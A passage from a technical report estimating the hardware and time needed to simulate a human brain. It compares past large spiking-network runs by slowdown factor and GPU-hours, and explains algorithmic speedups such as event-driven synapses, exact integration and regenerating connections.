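The last row is close to the 4,608 nodes that CerebroSim's full model required. Those nodes have a combined peak of 0.56 exaFLOP/s, most of which the program cannot use. Utilisation is low partly because the user has to take thousands of processors to get enough memory.

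If the brain has 10^15 synapses, storing them at 16 bytes each takes 16 petabytes, more than the 13 that LineShine has in total. Whether the largest current machines can hold such a model therefore depends on the true synapse count, unless the program regenerates synapses instead of storing them, as CerebroSim does.

Using only the fast memory would make the program quicker, but in the second and third rows it would require more nodes than LineShine has. Some newer chips trade even more capacity for speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Cerebras processors, each the size of a silicon wafer, whose memory delivers petabytes per second but holds only tens of gigabytes. Storing 1.6 petabytes would take tens of thousands of them.

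### Why the gap is growing

Peak speed has improved much faster than memory and links. Gholami and colleagues fitted growth rates to about 20 years of server hardware. The ten-year column below extends their two-year rates.

| | Growth every 2 years | Over 10 years at that rate | Reported over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0 times | 243 times | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 10 times | 100 times |
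| Link bandwidth | 1.4 times | 5 times | 30 times |

Every two years, a program limited by memory bandwidth speeds up by a factor of 1.6, while its utilisation falls by almost half. If these rates continued for ten years, a simulation that now reaches 1% of peak speed would run about 10 times faster but reach only 0.04% of peak. Extrapolating from peak speed would instead predict a speedup of 243 times.

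Memory capacity has also lagged behind peak speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004, with El Capitan. El Capitan's peak speed is about 42,400 times higher, but its memory capacity is only 540 times larger.

The most recent chips look slightly better. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, about four years later, peak speed at 16-bit precision rose sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold. Bandwidth thus doubled every two years instead of growing 1.6-fold. Part of the long-run rise in peak speed probably comes from the switch to shorter numbers, which Gholami and colleagues say increased hardware's computing capability more than tenfold.

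### Number precision

Scientific programs have mostly used 64-bit numbers, called double precision or FP64, which carry about 16 decimal digits. Much of AI uses 16-bit numbers, called FP16, which carry about three digits. A quoted peak speed is hard to interpret without knowing which format it refers to.

Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 10 exaFLOP/s for a human brain assumes FP16. They compare it with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose original 100,000 graphics processors had a theoretical FP16 peak of over 100 exaFLOP/s. At that peak, Colossus could run the model ten times faster than real time, but at 1% utilisation it would run ten times slower than real time. Even 1% may be too high, because CerebroSim's figure is a share of FP64 peak. Faster arithmetic units don't speed up a program that is waiting for memory, so it would use a smaller share of the higher FP16 peak.

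Using shorter numbers can speed up a program limited by memory bandwidth because it has less data to move. Shortening each synaptic weight from 64 bits to 16 reduces the data stored per synapse only from 16 bytes to 10, because the delay and the target neuron's index stay the same size. The program might therefore run 1.6 times faster, far less than the increase in peak speed.

Short numbers can also make the results wrong. Near −68 millivolts, FP16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625 millivolts. If a neuron at −68 should drift towards a resting voltage of −70, covering 1% of the remaining distance in each 0.1-millisecond step, its first step is 0.02 millivolts. The new voltage rounds back to −68, so the neuron never moves towards rest. Storing the voltage as a difference from the resting value solves this problem, because FP16 is much finer near zero. Another option is to use short numbers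 for the weights and longer ones for the voltages. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* found that coarse weights can preserve the main features of a network's activity. Individual neurons may still spike at different times than they would with finer weights, and an emulation may require those times to match.

### Building the network

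Before the first time step, the program has to create every neuron and connection, sort the connections so that it can find them quickly, and work out which processes need to receive which spikes. As Pronold and colleagues note, this setup time does not depend on the amount of biological time simulated, so it takes up a larger share of the total in short runs.

An earlier version of Golosio and colleagues' program took 686 seconds to build the network for their macaque model on ordinary processors. Each second of activity then took 16 seconds to simulate, so construction took longer than simulation for any run shorter than 43 seconds of biological time. Building the network directly on the graphics processors cut construction to 55.5 seconds and lowered that threshold to 3.7 seconds. Golosio and colleagues estimate that a network of 3.5 × 10^13 synapses, which would fill Italy's Leonardo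 supercomputer, would take about 92 seconds to build.

CerebroSim's set-up seems to take longer. Relative to a run on 144 nodes, the full run was 91% efficient during the simulation itself, but only 77% efficient when Feng and colleagues included starting up and finishing. Since the calculation took about 2,900 seconds, this gap implies at least nine minutes of overhead, during which all 18,432 nodes are occupied.

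Simulating a particular person's brain would require reading its connections from storage instead of generating them, and Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of complete wiring diagrams as future work. At 1 terabyte per second, reading 1.6 petabytes would take 27 minutes, no matter how short the simulation was.

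## How long past simulations took for each second of activity

A measured slowdown factor removes some of the guesswork from the formula T / t = C / (P × u), because the measured run time reflects both C and u, so neither has to be known separately. Since 2005, researchers have reported factors from more than 4 million down to 65 for networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. These networks differ in so many other ways that the factors are hard to interpret without some detail about each run.

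### From 50 days to 40 minutes

Izhikevich, who devised the two-variable neuron model, finished a simulation the size of a human brain in October 2005. His network had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, arranged like the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. One second of activity took about 50 days on 27 ordinary processors, a slowdown factor of 4.3 million. The processors had far too little memory to store the synapses, so the program regenerated them as it ran. Izhikevich reported alpha and gamma rhythms in the network, which also appear in recordings from living brains.

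*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) lists three IBM simulations from 2007, with 8 to 58 million neurons, that took 10 to 65 seconds for each simulated second. In 2009 IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. The paper gives the running time as 643 seconds per simulated second, multiplied by the average firing rate in spikes per second. At the network's average rate of 19.1, that comes to about 12,300 seconds, or 3.4 hours, for each simulated second.

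IBM announced that the simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, and news reports described it as a simulated cat brain. Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate pieces of rat cortex in detail, called the claim a hoax in an open letter to the company. He objected that IBM's neurons were single points, without the branches and ion channels of real cells, and that the network did not approach the complexity of even an ant's brain. IBM was right about the number of cells and connections, and the wiring drew on anatomical data from cats. But Markram was right that the headlines were misleading, because matching a cat's cell count does not show that a network can do anything a cat's brain does.

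In 2012 IBM reported simulating 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses on a Blue Gene/Q machine with 262,144 processors. Each simulated second took 388 seconds to run, with neurons spiking an average of 8.1 times per simulated second. The program, Compass, simulated the design of a new kind of computer chip, although the connections between regions followed data from macaque monkeys. The network had 40 times as many neurons as the 2009 network but less than twice as many synapses, because each neuron had only about 250 synapses instead of 5,500.

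### The K computer and "1% of the brain"

In 2013 a Japanese and German team ran a much more densely connected network on Japan's K computer. Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* reports that the network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses and ran on 82,944 processors. Each simulated second took 40 minutes, a slowdown factor of 2,400. The team connected the neurons at random and wanted to test the capacity of the machine and the NEST simulator, not to reproduce a brain's activity.

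Gizmodo also wrote that the network represented only 1% of the brain's network, which soon became the claim that K had simulated 1% of the human brain. The network had 2% as many neurons as the whole brain, or 11% as many as the cortex alone. It had 10% as many synapses if the brain has 10^14 and 1% as many if the brain has 10^15, so the 1% figure is right only for synapses, and only at the top of the usual range of estimates. More importantly, the network's wiring was random, so it was not a simulation of 1% of any brain. The neuroscientist Markus Diesmann, who worked on the run, was describing how large a network such computers can hold when he said they could represent "1% of the network of a human brain".

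K could not have run a whole-brain network, 100 times as large as this one, for any length of time, because this one already used about a petabyte of memory. It is therefore a mistake to multiply 40 minutes by 100 and conclude that a whole brain would take nearly three days. A machine with 100 times as many processors and 100 times the memory might run the larger network at nearly the same slowdown factor, if communication between processors did not slow it down.

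Two later runs on the K computer used brain-like layouts. In 2019, Jun Igarashi and colleagues simulated a sheet of cortex with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, taking 322 seconds for each second of activity. Their network had more than twice as many synapses as the 2013 one but ran about seven times faster. Its neurons connected mostly to their neighbours, so the program could keep much of the communication between nearby processors.

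In 2020, Yamaura and colleagues simulated a human-scale cerebellum of 68 billion neurons on all 82,944 nodes of the K computer. They report that each simulated second took 578 seconds, although the survey by Lu and colleagues lists 416. They tested the model on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and its neurons' activity patterns resembled recordings from animals. This is a more meaningful check than most large simulations have had. But the cerebellum probably contributes little to consciousness, and it has few synapses for its number of neurons.

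### 86 billion neurons on graphics processors

Lu, Du and their team at Fudan University in Shanghai later ran a network with as many neurons as a whole human brain. The journal version of their paper (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons running on 14,012 graphics processors, or GPUs. The team based the network on brain scans of one of its members, Jianfeng Feng. They divided his brain into 23,863 small cubes and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies. They used scans of nerve-fibre bundles to set how likely neurons in one cube were to connect to neurons in another.

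The team measured the slowdown factor at three average firing rates. Multiplying it by the number of GPUs and dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the GPU-hours per simulated second:

**14,012 × 65 / 3,600 = 253 GPU-hours**

| Spikes per neuron per second | Slowdown factor | GPU-hours per simulated second | Time for five seconds | GPU-hours for five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 | 253 | 5.4 minutes | 1,265 |
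| 15 | 78.8 | 307 | 6.6 minutes | 1,534 |
| 30 | 118.8 | 462 | 9.9 minutes | 2,312 |

The five-second columns assume a steady pace. Lu and colleagues ran the network for four seconds and timed only the last 0.8 seconds. The figures also leave out the time needed to load the network.

Even the lowest of these rates is well above the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith considers likely for the human brain. But a realistic rate would not make the run much faster. Going from 15 to 7 spikes per second reduced the slowdown factor by only 14, and if that trend continued down to 1 spike per second, the factor would still be about 55. The program updates every neuron once per simulated millisecond whether or not it fires, and each step lasts until the slowest GPU has finished.

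Arithmetic takes up very little of that time. By the team's equations, one neuron needs about 33 FLOP per step, excluding random noise generation. For 86 billion neurons and 1,000 steps, plus the synaptic events at 7 spikes per second, the total is about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second. At their combined peak of 151 petaFLOP/s, the GPUs could do this in 0.02 seconds, but the run took 65 seconds. On this rough count, utilisation was about 0.03%, even lower than CerebroSim's 1.1%.

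Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion synapses, twice the number of connections in their model, apparently because each connection acts on two types of receptor and they counted both. They gave neurons in the cortex and nearby regions an average of 1,000 incoming connections each, and those in the cerebellum and brainstem 100, for a total of 23.9 trillion. If each connection counts as one synapse, the model has about 24% of the synapses in a brain with 10^14, or 2.4% of those in a brain with 10^15.

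The simulation also appears to simplify how it stores connections. The preprint describes a table with 18 bytes for each connection, which would take 430 terabytes for the whole network, but the GPUs have 224 terabytes of memory in total. According to Golosio and colleagues, the program does not store information about individual synapses, which would explain how the network fitted.

### What the Fudan team tested

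To check that its program solves the equations correctly, the Fudan team placed a small, separate network inside the large one and also ran the same small network on ordinary processors. Over one second, every spike fell in the same millisecond in both versions, and the voltages differed by less than one part in 10,000.

The size of the time step caused a larger error. In a test with 1,000 neurons, voltages computed with 1-millisecond steps differed by about 5% from those computed with 1-microsecond steps after one second of activity, and the error grew in longer runs. Lu and colleagues consider this acceptable because they corrected the model by comparing it with brain scans taken 0.8 seconds apart. A five-second run without these corrections would drift further.

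Those scans came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. For Feng's brain at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team kept adjusting the strength of the model's synapses as each new scan came in, so the correlation measures how closely the model can follow data rather than how well it predicts them. The team did this fitting on a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 connections per neuron, then applied the fitted settings to larger versions.

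In a second experiment, a member of the team lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The researchers adjusted the input to the model's primary visual area until its activity there matched the scans, then let the activity spread through the rest of the simulated brain. The correlation between simulated and real signals averaged 0.52 across the whole brain and was 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the simulated activity had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, so the activity carried some information about the person's judgements. The model's input came from the recorded brain activity rather than the pictures themselves, because no suitable method existed for turning an image into the right spikes.

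Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the run, call it an important computational milestone and add that the experiments "paint the brain in broad strokes". They estimate that the run used about a tenth of an exascale machine's speed to simulate about a tenth of the brain's synapses, and infer that today's largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. Their inference is reasonable if slow runs are acceptable, since a simulation of every synapse would still be about 65 times slower than real time if speed grew in proportion to the machine.

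### Runs with detailed neurons

All the human-scale runs used point neurons. One of the largest simulations with compartment neurons is a model of a mouse's whole cortex, which American and Japanese researchers ran on Fugaku in 2025. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that it had almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute, an American research centre, supplied the biological data and the software that turned the data into a model.

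Feng and colleagues put the number of neurons in the mouse simulation at 9 million, or 62 for each of the 145,728 nodes. In CerebroSim, each node handled 4.7 million neurons. Nodes differ in power, and the developers may have used more of them to make the mouse run faster, but the gap gives some idea of how much computing power a detailed model needs. The announcement of the mouse run includes neither a slowdown factor nor a comparison with recordings from living mice. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute described the run as a technical milestone, and Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders in Japan, called it "only the first step".

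Smaller detailed models have published run times. The 2006 simulation of 22 million six-compartment neurons was 5,942 times slower than real time, according to the Fudan survey. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that a detailed model of the touch area of a rat's cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes, which is about 864 times slower than real time.

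### The planned run on JUPITER

Diesmann and other researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre plan to use JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, to simulate 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The plan builds on work by Golosio and colleagues, who concluded that their program could handle a network of this size on JUPITER.

That conclusion is an extrapolation. The largest network they simulated ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer and had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the planned number. To study larger sizes, they had four processes each build only the share of the network it would hold on a bigger machine. This gives the memory and construction time for each process, but it gives no slowdown factor for a full-size run because no neurons fire.

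In March 2026 the Jülich team was still preparing the simulation, and no result seems to have been published by early December. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, from June 2026, presents four projects on the machine, but not this simulation. The brain project among the four trained an AI model on images of 21 postmortem brains to map how their cells are arranged, and did not simulate neural activity.

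### Comparing the runs

| Run and machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model | Spikes per neuron per second | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005, 27 processors | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | 10,000 | Izhikevich | not stated | 4.3 million |
| Six-compartment network, 2006, Blue Gene/L | 22 million | 11 billion | 500 | Compartment | 6 | 5,942 |
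| IBM, 2009, Dawn | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 5,500 | Izhikevich | 19.1 | 12,300 |
| IBM, 2012, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 250 | Integrate-and-fire | 8.1 | 388 |
| Random network, 2013, K | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | Point neuron | not stated | 2,400 |
| Cortical sheet, 2019, K | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 4,100 | Integrate-and-fire | 4 | 322 |
| Cerebellum, 2020, K | 68 billion | about 3 trillion | about 46 | Point neuron | not stated | 578 |
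| Lu and colleagues, 2024, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 23.9 trillion (reported as 47.8) | 280 | Integrate-and-fire | 7 to 30 | 65 to 118.8 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Compartment | not stated | not in the announcement |

The number of neurons, which headlines usually give, is a poor guide to the size of a simulation. The random network on K had a fiftieth as many neurons as the Fudan network but almost half as many connections. Real cortical neurons have thousands of synapses each, so a model with a few hundred per neuron leaves out most of the computation. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times as much hardware. Their network would then need roughly 126,000 GPUs and at least 2,300 GPU-hours per simulated second, even if the run took no longer.

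The slowdown factor also depends heavily on the number of processors. Izhikevich's run took 50 days on 27 processors, or 32,400 processor-hours. If the work had been divided perfectly among 14,012 processors of the same kind, the run would have taken 2.3 hours, a slowdown factor of about 8,300 instead of 4.3 million.

GPU-hours account for the number of GPUs used. Golosio and colleagues' macaque model ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs, or 0.13 GPU-hours per simulated second. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny had earlier run a macaque model of the same size on a single GPU, 504 times slower than real time, or 0.14 GPU-hours per simulated second. The slowdowns differ by a factor of 34, but the two runs took nearly the same amount of GPU time. GPU-hours don't account for newer GPUs doing more computation per hour than older ones.

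Differences in firing rate are harder to correct for. One option is to multiply a run's number of synapses by its firing rate and divide by its slowdown factor, which gives the number of synaptic events handled per second of computer time. IBM's 2009 run handled 1.4 × 10^10, its 2012 run 3.3 × 10^11, and the Fudan run 2.6 × 10^12 at 7 spikes per second. But at 30 spikes per second, the same Fudan program on the same machine reached 6 × 10^12. The measure favours networks that fire a lot, because updating the neurons takes the same amount of computation however often they fire. The Fudan team's chart of earlier runs has the same bias, since it divides each slowdown factor by the firing rate.

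Some of the faster runs also do less work at each step or take fewer steps. The Fudan network uses steps of 1 millisecond, while IBM's 2009 network and the later ones on K use steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In the Fudan network, spikes arrive without delay and synapses never change, so the program does not have to track spikes in transit or update weights. IBM's 2009 network had both delays and changing synapses. Part of the difference between 12,300 and 65 therefore comes from a simpler model.

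Random wiring can make a simulation slower or faster. In the 2013 network on the K computer, a neuron's targets could be anywhere in the machine, which is the worst case for communication. But a program can also save memory by regenerating random connections instead of storing them, as Izhikevich's did. Real wiring can't be regenerated this way, but it has more local structure, which a simulation could use to reduce communication.

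### Why none of these runs is an emulation of a person

The Fudan network comes closest, since it is based on scans of one man's brain. But an average cube of cortex in the model holds about 834,000 neurons. The scans show only how much grey matter each cube contains and how strongly fibre bundles link it to other cubes, not which way signals travel along the fibres. The program chose the individual connections at random and drew their weights from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Different random numbers would have produced a different network that fitted Feng's scans equally well. If his memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, neither network would contain them.

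Fitting the model to his brain activity could not supply the missing information. The resting scan consisted of 400 images of the 23,863 cubes, or about 9.5 million readings, while the full model has 49.5 trillion parameters, more than 5 million for every reading. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that the synaptic strengths of neurons of the same type in the same cube, or in the same layer of it, come from a shared distribution, and estimated only the distributions. This is a sensible way to model regional activity, but it averages out the differences between individual cells.

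To set the starting state, which also did not come from Feng, the team adjusted the strength of the synapses until neurons in a small test network fired steadily at 10 to 20 spikes per second. They then used those settings in the large network.

The other simulations are further from modeling a particular individual's brain. IBM used general anatomical data from cats and macaques, the 2013 network on K wasn't based on anatomical data, and the mouse model combines measurements from many animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the simulations that approach human scale as feasibility studies with simplified biology. They add that researchers very rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same brain, even for small animals.

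Using a real person's wiring would also change the measured GPU time. Storing that person's 10^14 synapses at 18 bytes each would take 1.8 petabytes, eight times the memory of all 14,012 GPUs in the Fudan run. That run took 253 GPU-hours per simulated second for a network that did not have to store such wiring.

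## Faster algorithms that leave the brain model unchanged

The Fudan network took 253 GPU-hours per simulated second, a figure that depends on the program as well as the model. A better program can solve the same equations with fewer operations, less memory or less waiting. The simulated neurons still fire at the same times, apart from the effects of rounding errors.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

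A time-driven program that updates 10^14 synapses 10,000 times per second of biological time needs 10^19 FLOP/s. An event-driven program handles a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once per second, the number of synapse updates falls by a factor of

**steps per second / spikes per second = 10^4 / 1 = 10^4**

However, a spike affects the receiving neuron for several milliseconds, and the program still has to track that effect. In the alpha-function model, each synapse has two changing numbers, x and g, which the program multiplies by the same constants at every step. Multiplying 1,160 numbers by a constant and then adding them up gives the same total as adding them first and multiplying once. A program can therefore keep one x and one g for all of a neuron's excitatory synapses and another pair for its inhibitory ones. When a spike arrives, the program adds the synaptic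 weight to the shared x and has nothing more to do for that synapse. The NEST documentation page *Integrating neural models using exact integration* explains that the simulator lumps together all the spikes that reach a neuron in the same step. This only works if the synapses in each group act at the same speed and their effects simply add up.

By Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, such a program no longer emulates individual synapses, because it has no separate g for each one. It still emulates the neurons, whose voltages and spikes stay the same.

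An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 FLOP per step, and each of its two pairs of shared numbers takes 7, or 18 FLOP in total. The whole-brain count becomes

**neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 × 18 = 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s**

**synapses: 10^14 × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 10^14 FLOP/s**

The total is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 640 times less than 10^19. It is higher than the earlier event-driven figure of 3.5 × 10^15, which was based on treating each spike's effect as an instant jump in voltage.

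Neuron updates now make up more than 99% of the arithmetic, and lower firing rates don't reduce them. Raising the rate from 1 to 10 spikes per second adds only 6% to the total. More complex neurons need more arithmetic per update, so event-driven synapses save a smaller share of the total. The table assumes 10^14 synapses, one spike per neuron per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s with time-driven synapses | FLOP/s with event-driven synapses | Reduction |
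|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 640 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1 compartment | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 88 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 1.1 × 10^19 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 18 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 | almost none |

Each compartment needs its own shared x and g, because its voltage differs from its neighbours'. With 1,000 compartments, each has only about one synapse, so there is nothing to combine.

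Memory traffic falls too, though not quite as much as arithmetic. Reading and writing x and g moves 32 bytes per synapse at every step, or 3.2 × 10^19 bytes per simulated second. Even if everything fitted in LineShine's fast memory, this would take about three minutes. The event-driven program moves about 80 bytes for each neuron update and perhaps 144 for each synaptic event, including the unused parts of memory blocks. That comes to 8 × 10^16 bytes, or about half a second at full bandwidth. Scattered memory access and messages between processes would make the real run slower.

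The Potjans-Diesmann microcircuit, a standard test for brain simulators, provides a check on these counts. It represents the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of the benchmark, reports about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten seconds of the circuit's activity. A time-driven program would make 3 × 10^13 synapse updates in those ten seconds, about 3,100 times the number of synaptic events. The formula gives the same ratio for the neurons' average firing rate of 3.2 spikes per second.

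In this model, neuron updates and synaptic events are almost equally common, at 7.7 × 10^8 and 9.6 × 10^8 per second. Cortical neurons have many more synapses than the average brain neuron, so a simulation that leaves out the cerebellum would spend a larger share of its time on synapses.

Updating neurons only when spikes reach them would save much less. If neurons fire once per second, the average neuron receives about 1,160 spikes per second, so the program would make about a ninth as many neuron updates as with 10,000 steps per second. But the gaps between spikes vary, so the program would have to calculate new exponentials for each gap instead of reusing constants. With three exponentials at ten FLOP each, an update would take 48 FLOP instead of 18, which reduces the saving to a factor of about three. In the microcircuit, each neuron receives about 12,400 spikes per second, which is more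 than the number of steps, so there would be no saving.

### Synapses that change

Event-driven updates also work for some synapses that change with use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, a synapse's resources recover between spikes along a known curve, so a program can store the time of the last spike and calculate the whole recovery when the next one arrives. If this takes 30 FLOP, all the brain's synapses need 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a fifth of what the simple neurons need. This shortcut does not work for a synapse whose state responds continuously to the receiving cell's voltage, because that voltage is not known in advance.

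Learning causes a different problem because it requires finding a neuron's incoming synapses. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, these synapses can strengthen when the neuron fires, but simulators usually store synapses by sending neuron, which makes outgoing connections easy to read and incoming ones hard to find. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* describes this as a problem for every simulator that supports this kind of learning. The number of synapse updates only doubles, but the additional ones are scattered across memory. Some small chips have memory that can be read in both directions, but it takes up a lot of silicon. Others avoid the search with a rule that uses the receiving neuron's voltage instead of its spike times, but this changes the brain model.

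### Solving the neuron equations

An ordinary time step treats the rate of change as constant until the next step, which introduces a small error. Suppose a neuron's voltage starts above its resting level and decays toward it with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. After 10 milliseconds, 36.8% of the difference should remain, but steps of 1 millisecond give 34.9% and steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 36.6%.

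Exact integration removes this error for linear equations, in which effects add up and the constants do not change. Over a step of length h, a decaying voltage shrinks by exactly e^(−h/τ), where τ is its time constant. The program calculates this factor once, before the simulation starts, and then multiplies by it at every step. For a neuron with one group of alpha-function synapses, the full update is

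**new x = D × x + W**

**new g = D × g + h × D × x**

**new v = M × v + P × x + Q × g**

Here v is the voltage above rest, g is the synaptic current and W is the total weight of the arriving spikes. D and M are the decay factors for the synapses and the membrane, and P and Q are constants that determine how much x and g affect the voltage during the step. With a second group for inhibitory synapses, an update takes 17 FLOP plus the additions for arriving spikes, about the same as the approximate method. The formulas for P and Q divide by the difference between the two time constants, so they become unreliable when the time constants are nearly equal, and NEST handles that case separately.

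The program can then take longer steps without making the voltage less accurate. Updating the brain's neurons would take about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with steps of 1 millisecond, compared with 1.5 × 10^16 with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. But the program would still round spike times to the nearest millisecond, which can distort how groups of neurons synchronise. *Exact subthreshold integration with continuous spike times* shows how to avoid this rounding while keeping regular steps, by estimating when a neuron crossed its threshold between two steps.

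Exact integration works if each spike delivers a fixed pulse of current. Models with synapses whose current depends on the receiving neuron's voltage still need approximate methods and suitably short time steps, as do the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which are nonlinear.

In compartment models, neighbouring compartments exchange current so quickly that simple updates can become unstable unless the time steps are extremely short. Simulators avoid this by calculating all of a cell's new voltages together, with each one depending on the new voltages of its neighbours. A cell with N compartments therefore requires solving N simultaneous equations, which takes a general method about two-thirds of N³ FLOP, or 670 million for 1,000 compartments.

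In the 1980s Michael Hines, who developed the NEURON simulator, used the tree shape of a neuron to solve the same equations much faster. The program starts at the tips of the branches. A tip has only one neighbour, so the program can express the tip's voltage in terms of that neighbour's and remove the tip from the equations. It repeats this inwards until only the cell body remains, solves for the cell body's voltage, and then works back out to the tips. This gives the same answer as the general method and takes about 8 FLOP per compartment, or 8,000 for 1,000 compartments. The work in a compartment model therefore grows only in proportion to the number of compartments. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take 120 FLOP per compartment, so the solver adds about 7%.

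The method works only if the compartments form a tree, and direct electrical connections between neurons can create loops. It is also poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs), because each compartment can be calculated only after the ones further out. GPU programs compensate by processing many neurons, or many branches, at the same time. CoreNEURON, an optimised version of NEURON's calculating engine, runs on both GPUs and processors with many cores. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* reports that CoreNEURON uses less memory and runs faster than NEURON.

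### Exchanging spikes less often

Spikes take time to travel between neurons, so a simulator doesn't have to exchange them between processes at every step. Suppose the shortest delay between neurons on different processes is 1 millisecond. A spike fired now cannot affect another process for ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so every process can run ten steps before exchanging spikes. This reduces the number of exchanges per simulated second from 10,000 to 1,000 without changing the results. At the 20 microseconds estimated earlier for synchronising LineShine's processes, the minimum synchronisation time per simulated second falls from 0.2 to 0.02 seconds. The average message also grows from about 350 bytes to 3,500, close to the size at which network links become efficient.

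The shortest delay sets the schedule for sending spikes across the whole brain, even if nearly all the other delays are much longer. In CerebroSim's model the average delay is 75.7 steps, but the shortest is a single step, so a fixed schedule would save nothing. Feng and colleagues instead use each connection's own delay. At every step, their program first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses spare network capacity to send spikes that are due later, unless too many messages are already waiting.

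CerebroSim also passes spikes along in stages. It arranges its processes in a virtual grid, where each process communicates directly only with those in line with it along one of the grid's dimensions. In a grid of 64 × 64 × 72, for example, any of the 294,912 processes could reach any other in at most three stages. Each would communicate directly with 197 others, although it sends spikes to about 19,000 on average. At each stage, the program combines messages going the same way. Feng and colleagues tested several layouts, and three-dimensional grids performed 10% to 94% better than the others.

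These changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster, cutting its running time to between 28% and 63% of the original. Part of the gain comes from the method used for comparison, in which every process received all the others' spikes and discarded those it did not need. A simulator that already sends spikes only where they are needed would probably gain less.

Threads within a process can also wait for one another while delivering spikes in parallel, because programs often use locks to stop two threads from changing the same neuron's input at once. CerebroSim assigns each receiving neuron to one thread. Every thread reads all the arriving spikes but updates only its own neurons, so the program needs no locks. This greatly shortened spike delivery, and on 144 nodes it also reduced the rest of the running time from 66.1 to 45.9 seconds.

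Feng and colleagues also reduced the wait for memory by fetching the next synapse while the processor worked on the current one. Fetching one synapse ahead worked best. Fetching further ahead slowed the program by loading unneeded data.

### Regenerating synapses

Storing 10^14 synapses takes one or more petabytes, but if a program chose the connections at random, it can regenerate them when needed instead of storing them. A pseudo-random number generator turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. In *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation*, each neuron has its own seed. When the neuron fires, the program uses the seed to generate the list of target neurons and the properties of each synapse, delivers the spike, and discards the list. It regenerates the same list at the next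 spike.

Izhikevich used this approach for his 2005 simulation, and Knight and Nowotny (2020) adapted it to graphics processors (GPUs) in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*. It suits GPUs well because their arithmetic units are often idle while data is fetched from memory. Knight and Nowotny ran the macaque model on a single GPU with 24.2 billion synapses, which would have taken about 390 gigabytes to store at 16 bytes each.

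Borfitz (2021) reports in *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* that each simulated second took 7.7 minutes in one state of the model and 8.4 in another. An earlier run on one rack of an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer had taken about 12 minutes per simulated second. Knight told Borfitz that newer supercomputers were much faster than either, but he estimated that his method used about a tenth of their energy. The method's main benefit is that it needs fewer machines.

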